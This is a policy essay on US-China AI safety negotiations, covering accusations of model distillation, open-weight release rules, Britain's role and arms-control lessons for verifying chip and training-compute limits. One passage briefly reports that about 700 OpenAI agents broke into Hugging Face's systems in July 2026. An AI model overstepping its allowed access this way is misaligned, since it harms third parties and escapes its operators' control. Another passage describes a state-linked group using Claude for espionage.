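### The distillation dispute

The US government also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means sending a model many requests, recording its answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the first model's weights. Records of the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached its answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American developers' terms of use forbid outsiders from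 distilling their models to build competing ones.

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies' advisory, says the campaigns began by late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

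China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). It has also accused the US of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported.

The best-known case is also the most doubtful. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with know-how from Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot attributes K3 to its own design. Khalid cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July and K3 came out on 16 July. Two weeks is far too short to collect Fable's answers and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June, but it withdrew the model a few days later, so the earlier release added too little time to make the accusation plausible.

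However, the timing is a defence only against the charge about Fable. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models, and the agencies' broader accusation covers nearly two years and six companies. Distillation can save a developer time and money even if it isn't enough to reach the frontier. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be there, and he may well be right.

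American companies and officials have responded with smaller measures. Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou also noted that by mid-October Washington had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its export blacklist. A few days later the US government told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It also sanctioned five Chinese companies, but over trade secrets that a former Google engineer had stolen, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

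China's commerce ministry objected to both moves in a single statement, which also asked the US to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing links safety talks to trade penalties, though Washington may regard them as separate matters.

### The case for staying ahead

Trump argues against restraint on the grounds that the country leading in AI "wins", that the US is leading, and that stronger regulation could let China overtake it. On this view, a safety rule that slows American companies helps a rival that will not slow down. A government that accepted the rule would lose economic and military power and, with it, any influence over how the rival used AI.

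In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". He wants the US to keep its chip restrictions and to cooperate with China on pacing. The two aims are compatible if the US wants a lead in order to have time to spend on safety. By AISI's measure of cyber skills, Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so American companies could lose that lead if they alone paused for a year. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants tighter controls to keep the US as far ahead as possible, but agrees that these would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

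The argument for staying ahead is strong against one country pausing alone but much weaker against both pausing, provided each can be sure that the other has, because then neither gains on the other. American officials can hardly rely fully on both this argument and their agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. If that claim is true, Chinese developers depend on having better American models to copy, so an American pause would slow them too. If Moonshot is right that its progress is its own, it would keep going during an American pause, and the argument for staying ahead is stronger.

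### Containment, and dangers to both

Many in China suspect that American talk of safety is another way to hold their country back. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of opinion around the May summit, includes a more careful version of the argument from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Cai supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open models, cloud services and scientific exchange as threats.

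The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei combined a call for a slowdown with measures to slow China in particular. It applies less to the chip controls, which Washington has justified by military advantage from the start. The habit is mutual. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's national vulnerability database described what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

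Several people in both countries, including Xiao of Tsinghua University, reply that some dangers would harm both the US and China, whichever leads in AI. Terrorists could use either country's models. A malfunctioning system could send a false warning or start a cyberattack that the other side mistook for a deliberate one. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi need only "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

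They can point to an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao writes that an open model from Z.AI helped to contain the agents. Z.AI is one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation two months later.

The reply works best for biological weapons and accidents, which neither government wants. It works less well for cyberattacks, because both want to be able to carry them out. Khalid cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. He also cites a report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive operations. Each government would like to keep such tools away from criminals, but neither has offered to give them up. Xiao's proposals, which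 include a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities and a list of protected infrastructure such as power grids, allow for this and would not restrict ordinary espionage.

### Open weights and unequal rules

A rule on releasing models would affect the two countries very differently, because most American frontier developers keep their weights secret and most Chinese developers publish theirs. If both governments agreed that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, most American companies could already comply, but most Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their weights, which is how they compete.

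Other rules would fall more heavily on the Americans:

| Possible rule | Effect on American developers | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to withdraw any released model | Small: most sell access and can switch it off | Severe: they would have to stop publishing weights |
| Test every model before release | A delay, with a chance to correct mistakes afterwards | A delay, and no way to recall copies if the test misses something |
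| Stay below a limit on training compute | Severe: they have the most chips | Smaller at first: chip controls already limit them |
| Test models that stay inside the company | Severe: their strongest models may stay there for months | Smaller, if they publish soon after training |

The safety argument for restricting open weights applies even to the largest models, because their size only slightly limits who can run them. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips even before the model runs. A laptop could not run it, but a criminal group with money could easily rent enough chips.

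There are also arguments for open models. Independent researchers can examine one without the developer's permission, and a small country can run one without depending on an American company that Washington might order to cut off its access. If the agencies are right about the proxies, closed access also leaks.

MacCarthy and Schonander therefore think the US should not use safety talks to press China to give up open models. China would see this as an attack on its companies, and it would contradict American policy, which also encourages open models. Bessent said in September that the US needs more of them to counter China's. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest instead that the US and China work together to make safeguards harder to remove, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

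In principle, a balanced agreement could combine rules from the table, with China accepting limits on releases and the US accepting limits on compute or on internal models. MacCarthy and Schonander want no bargaining in the talks, and they reject giving China better chips in return for limits on open models. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them. Parallel action is easier to start, but it can't produce a rule that either side would refuse to adopt alone.

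### Who sits at the table

MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

In 2026 the delegations match better, because Bessent and He Lifeng are both senior economic officials. But Bessent's roles conflict. He leads the safety talks but has also floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and in November he publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

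A negotiator with this much power could be useful, since an official who can threaten sanctions can presumably also hold them back. But Chinese officials can't easily separate his safety proposals from his threats. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington imposed new measures in November, when both governments had promised another exchange on AI. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own, which left Washington to set the terms.

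Most of the people who understand the models work at companies and universities, while governments have the power to decide. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are the missing element. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI would have known more about what its agents were doing than any Treasury official. Communication also depends on the right people answering the telephone. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

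### Britain as a broker

Britain presents itself as a neutral mediator but is on the American side in most of these disputes. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), it was one of the seven founding signatories when Pax Silica, the US-led group behind the San Francisco Declaration, began in December 2025. It also signed the declaration, in which the members describe themselves as "aligned partners". China launched its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in 2026.

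Chinese officials also have an older reason to wonder whether a British position on AI would survive American pressure. In July 2020 Britain ordered its telecoms companies to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new American sanctions had made Huawei's supply of chips less reliable.

Being an American ally does not rule Britain out as a broker. American officials may listen to an ally when they would not listen to a neutral country, and Britain did bring China to Bletchley despite objections at home. But it has limited political influence with Beijing, and it needs to offer something both sides find useful. Its best offer is probably technical expertise. AISI has tested models from both countries, so it could publish test methods that Chinese and American laboratories can each repeat. If the laboratories get the same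 results, Chinese officials can use the tests without having to trust Britain.

### What verification could change

Better verification would remove only some of these obstacles. Much depends on what each government wants. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or race ahead, and each scores the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The invented scores below illustrate three attitudes a government might have.

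| Outcome | Afraid of being cheated | Tempted to cheat | Expects to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that fears being cheated would like both sides to hold back, but not to be the only one that does. Suppose it values both holding back at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks there is a three-in-four chance that its rival is secretly racing, holding back is worth 0.75 on average and racing 1.25, so it races. If inspections lower its estimate to one in four, holding back is worth 2.25 and racing 1.75, so it holds back. Verification can therefore solve this problem without any threat of punishment, provided it brings the estimate below one half.

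Reassurance about the rival isn't enough for a government tempted to cheat, because it does best by racing while the rival holds back. But if the rival notices in time and starts racing too, the cheating government's payoff is 1 instead of 4. With these payoffs, complying is the better choice once the chance of detection in time is above one in three. Verification works here only if it detects cheating quickly enough for the rival to catch up.

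A government that expects to win prefers an open race to mutual restraint, even if inspectors could prove that its rival was keeping its promises. Trump's public remarks, taken at face value, fit this description, since he thinks the US is ahead and has dismissed the danger. China could also prefer to race, but because it is behind. A mutual pause might keep it in second place, and Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

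Evidence about the danger could change such a government's mind. If it came to believe that an open race might end in catastrophe even for the winner, it would find a race less attractive, and an agreement would become possible. Shared test results and honest reports of accidents could provide some of this evidence, though a government may still doubt what comes from a rival.

The trade disputes divide in a similar way. When the United States is worried about who is using a chip, checks can partly replace a ban, as the conditions on the H200 already show. An examiner with access to a company's training records could also look for evidence of distillation, though the company would risk exposing its secrets. But if the United States wants China to have less computing power regardless of how China uses it, proof of good behaviour gives it no reason to sell.

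## What arms control teaches about checking a rival

From 1972 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to check what weapons the other was building, even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Inspectors working under other treaties have checked stocks of uranium and nerve gas. These methods worked best on weapons that were large and slow to build, and worst on those a state could make secretly in an ordinary-looking factory. Advanced AI shares some features with both kinds of weapon.

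### Satellites over missile silos

When the US and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers in 1972, neither would let the other's inspectors in. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, describes intensive research into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on "national technical means", which mostly meant spy satellites, backed by radar and intercepted signals.

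In Article V of the interim agreement, *SALT I* (1972), each side agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. The promise about concealment made the satellites far more useful, because if one side built a new roof over a missile field, the other could object to the roof without having to prove what was underneath.

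Satellites were enough because a missile silo is large, stays put and takes a long time to build. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites. The paper finds the same pattern between the world wars, when the great powers limited big warships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

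A frontier data centre is easy to spot, like a warship, but its use is hard to check, like that of an aircraft factory. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Inspectors at the gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Many were on mobile launchers that could move at night and evade satellites, so both governments accepted inspectors. Over 13 years, the US carried out 540 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 311, according to *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (International Information Programs, US State Department, 2001). In the first three years, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles with each other's inspectors watching. Each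 also kept inspectors permanently at one missile plant in the other's country.

New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as the number remained obvious. The inspectors therefore learned very little beyond the number of warheads on that missile.

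Russia stopped admitting inspectors and, in February 2023, stopped sending data, leaving the United States to rely on its own monitoring, such as satellites. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the department could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. U.S. monitoring could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one. A few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has more than a thousand, so this was probably good enough for security, though not for establishing legal compliance.

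The treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will tour each other's territory soon. China refuses for now to join nuclear disarmament talks, but it has accepted routine inspections of its chemical sites under a different treaty.

### Keeping accounts of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Its main method is material accounting. A government declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors start with the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and check by measurement that the remainder is there. They put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. If more is missing than measurement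 error can explain, the government has to account for it.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023.

Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older IAEA system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system. The agency can now investigate suspicious sites more easily in countries that accept the newer rules, often after a tip from an intelligence service.

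Accounts of nuclear material also depend on continued inspection, as Iran has shown since Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A few days before the strikes, IAEA inspectors verified more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 240 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and the agency counts 25 kg of it as enough for a weapon. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the agency does not know where the uranium is now. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the US, Britain, France and Germany as warning that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half.

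Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

### Inspections on demand, and a treaty without any

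The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused government may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. The hosts can still protect secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers or negotiating which rooms to open. They must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

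Four and a half days is probably too short to remove every trace of nerve gas production, especially with inspectors watching the exits. But it is plenty of time to delete a model or send it elsewhere, so a challenge inspection of a data centre would need either much faster access or records that the operator could not alter.

No government appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not request one even after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which it blamed on Russia. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused country, or that the accused would demand one in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

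The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians along with the US and Britain, expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the convention took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

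Inspections might not have caught it either, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of objection explains why arms control is so rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked. Governments seldom do this because the inspectors would also learn a great deal that has nothing to do with cheating.

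In their model, a deal works only if inspections are intrusive enough to make cheating too risky but don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose it takes visits to 30 bases to deter cheating, but after 20 visits the inspectors' government would know enough to destroy all the bases. No number of visits meets both conditions, so the two countries go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

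Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The places it guarded most closely were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had hidden weapons work and also protected Saddam's life. The US was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the view that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect him, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the conflict between transparency and security, the US would have been satisfied and the 2003 war avoided. That is harder to establish because the US may have wanted Saddam gone anyway.

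Iran now makes a similar complaint. Before it suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, it accused the agency of passing on details that helped Israel and the US choose their targets, according to Morning Star's *Iran suspends co-operation with UN nuclear watchdog*. The accusation is Iran's own, and Iran would also have reason to keep inspectors out if it were hiding uranium. But other governments can see that a country declared a plant one day and was attacked the next, whether or not the two were connected.

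Inspection is riskier for model weights than for most weapons, because an inspector who could read a developer's servers might copy the model itself, while counting the warheads on a missile reveals only their number. Even a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on a drive the size of a pocket calculator. If a company keeps its weights secret, a single theft could give away a product that cost billions to develop.

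A data centre's location is often public, or visible from space, but a plan of the interior would show a saboteur where the power enters, which cooling plant serves which hall and where the network cables run. A count of chips could also be sensitive. Coe and Vaynman quote British ministers in the 1930s who opposed inspections because they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". A chip count might likewise show Washington how short of chips China is, or how many it has obtained despite the export controls.

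The INF negotiators resolved this conflict by narrowing the inspections. The US first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. Under the final deal, the Americans at the missile plant in Russia used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An AI equivalent would confirm that a computation had stayed within a limit without showing anyone the weights.

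Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why they might not. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but Beijing would hardly accept an American ally's agency inside Chinese data centres.

### How likely detection has to be

Inspections do not need to catch every breach. Suppose that a government gains G if it cheats without anyone noticing and loses C if someone catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. Let p be the chance that it gets caught. On average, cheating costs it p × C and brings it (1 − p) × G, so the threat of detection deters it when

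p × C > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G / (G + C).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/40, or 25%. If the gain is 90 and the loss is still 30, the chance has to exceed 90/120, or 75%. The last column of the table shows how many separate checks it would take to reach each threshold if each check had a one-in-ten chance of finding the breach.

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (C) | Chance of detection must exceed | Checks needed |
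|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| 90 | 30 | 75% | 14 |
| 970 | 30 | 97% | 34 |

The estimate of thirty-four checks is optimistic because it assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding a violation. Repeated visits to declared sites will not find a data centre at an undeclared one. The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones.

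How much a cheat loses if caught depends on how the other side would respond. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, cheats can expect to lose less. If the loss falls from 30 to 10, the chance of detection must double to deter a cheat who stands to gain 10.

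If a lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain enormously by cheating and might face no penalty, because once ahead it could ignore sanctions. Detecting a breach would therefore help only if other countries could still respond. Inspectors would need to be almost certain of catching a breach early, a standard no arms control system has had to meet.

Experts disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Chinese open-weight models are currently only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and if rivals can always catch up that quickly, a secret advance would bring little advantage. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. How much inspection an agreement needs therefore depends on a forecast that neither government can check in advance.

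Negotiators can also reduce the gain from cheating by setting a looser limit, which needs less stringent verification. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because ten hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use a hundred times the compute allowed under MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴, but would gain a cheat almost nothing under a ceiling of 10²⁷.

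### Uranium, missiles, chips and weights

AI is partly easier to check than nuclear weapons and partly much harder, depending on whether the agreement limits the hardware or the models.

| | Counting it | Copying or hiding it | How soon a breach matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | By weight and radiation | Impossible to copy; enough for a bomb is easy to hide | Within weeks |
| Long-range missiles | One by one | Slow to build; mobile ones can move | Over months or years |
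| AI chips | One by one, but civilians use the same ones | Hard to make; small groups easy to hide, huge clusters difficult | After weeks or months of training |
| Model weights | Pointless: one copy is as useful as a thousand | Copied in minutes | At once, given enough chips to run them |

Chips are the most promising things to count, since only a few factories can make the best ones. A rule that depends on knowing where every copy of a model is would be almost impossible to check, because an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could move K3's 1,400 gigabytes abroad in about 19 minutes.

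Training also happens too quickly for past inspection schedules. New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, or one about every five weeks. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Inspectors could visit before and after the training run and see the same racks of chips both times, so they would need continuous monitoring or reliable records. But building the cluster takes much longer than the training run, so satellite images and chip sales should give some warning.

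Checking a rival is harder when the technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a dilemma for states, which want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Intermediate-range missiles had little civilian use, but hospitals, banks and schools use the chips that can train a dangerous model.

### Baker's qualified optimism

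Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, though successful cheating would not appear in the record. The weaker systems that came before them did fail.

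Baker then considered how to verify agreements on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, partly through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. Companies would worry about secrecy, but the US and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost no more than the ones that countries already accept for nuclear material.

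The conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. It also depends on governments setting up a limited system early, with powers they can extend when they have the political will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the US and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

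*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more doubtful about the comparison. It argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings and reach a verdict that all other experts would accept.

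This is a strong objection to any rule about what a model can do or how it will behave. It applies much less to a limit on chips or compute, which are physical quantities. Baker's argument is mostly about hardware, but one of its examples is a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber skills reach a set level. Inspectors could establish which chips were used for training and still disagree about how well the model can hack.

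Baker's second preparation also takes time. Nearly 30 years passed between the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the stronger IAEA rules of 1997, and only the near miss in Iraq persuaded governments to accept those rules. Baker wrote in 2023 that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority. It is a higher priority now, but Washington and Beijing have not yet set up even the limited system that Baker recommended as a start.

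## Counting chips and finding large training runs

The easiest way to begin the limited system that Baker recommended would be to count AI chips, which are harder to hide than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers alternatives such as tracking electricity, which it rejects because electricity has too many other uses.

Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore watch a few dozen factories instead of millions of computers if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperated.

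### How big a forbidden run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run, well below its maximum, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish the training run in 90 days. Each chip would draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, for a total of about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 150,000 British homes use.

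Newer chips reduce all these numbers. We assume that Nvidia's B300 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, 2.5 times the H100's rate, and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in training | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 1.16 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 12,900 |
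| Power | 45 MW | 26 MW |

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that in 2026 the US will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. The run's 12,900 chips would be about 0.2% of the American total, or between 8% and 21% of Huawei's. A secret American run would therefore be harder to spot in the production figures than a secret Chinese one that relied on Huawei.

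The size of a forbidden run also depends on the agreement's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s and includes California's reporting threshold for comparison.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure appears | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
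| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ | *Building the Pause Button* | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 320,000 | 450 MW |

A training run just above 10²⁷ FLOP needs one of the largest data centres in the world, while one just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs about as much electricity as a large supermarket. A lower limit is safer in principle, but inspectors would have to find much smaller facilities to enforce it.

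### From one scheme to several layers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early scheme for checking such limits. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Under the scheme, governments would track who owns every specialised AI chip. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask their owners to account for the fingerprints.

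Shavit wanted inspectors to handle the chips because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its built-in security. This tends to leave physical damage that an inspector can look for. If a company didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre, it could send the servers chosen for inspection to a neutral site with their storage drives removed.

The scheme had a gap from the start because by 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and nobody had a list of where they were. The gap has grown with the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

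In 2025 Baker and colleagues divided verification into three parts. Inspectors have to establish that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and follows the rules, that nobody is doing undeclared work on known chips, and that there are no large groups of unknown chips. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade.

Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods for each part, so that a cheat who defeats one must still defeat the others. They describe six layers: features built into chips, two kinds of device attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They rely mainly on people to detect hidden sites, and on tracking each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. They treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined government could evade them.

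One option is to make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digital licence, which the inspecting side would issue only for chips it could account for. Chips at a secret site would then slow down or stop soon after their last licence ran out. However, a government that can withhold licences can also shut down its rival's AI industry, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept. Requiring several parties to approve each refusal could reduce this risk, but the chips would still have to resist tampering by a state that owns them.

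*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be within a few years, given serious work on the equipment. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

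Research in 2026 has made more progress on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data going in and out of a declared cluster, but does not cover undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found the same imbalance across eight earlier proposals. They think enforcement will fail first in the search for hidden chips, because that search gets harder as dangerous training runs get smaller, while registered chips remain monitored however small the run.

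### Registering chips and checking where they are

A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. In Koopmanschap and Barten's version, inspectors would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. The parties would refuse by default to sell chips to anyone outside the system, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Each country would also declare its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room for undeclared chips.

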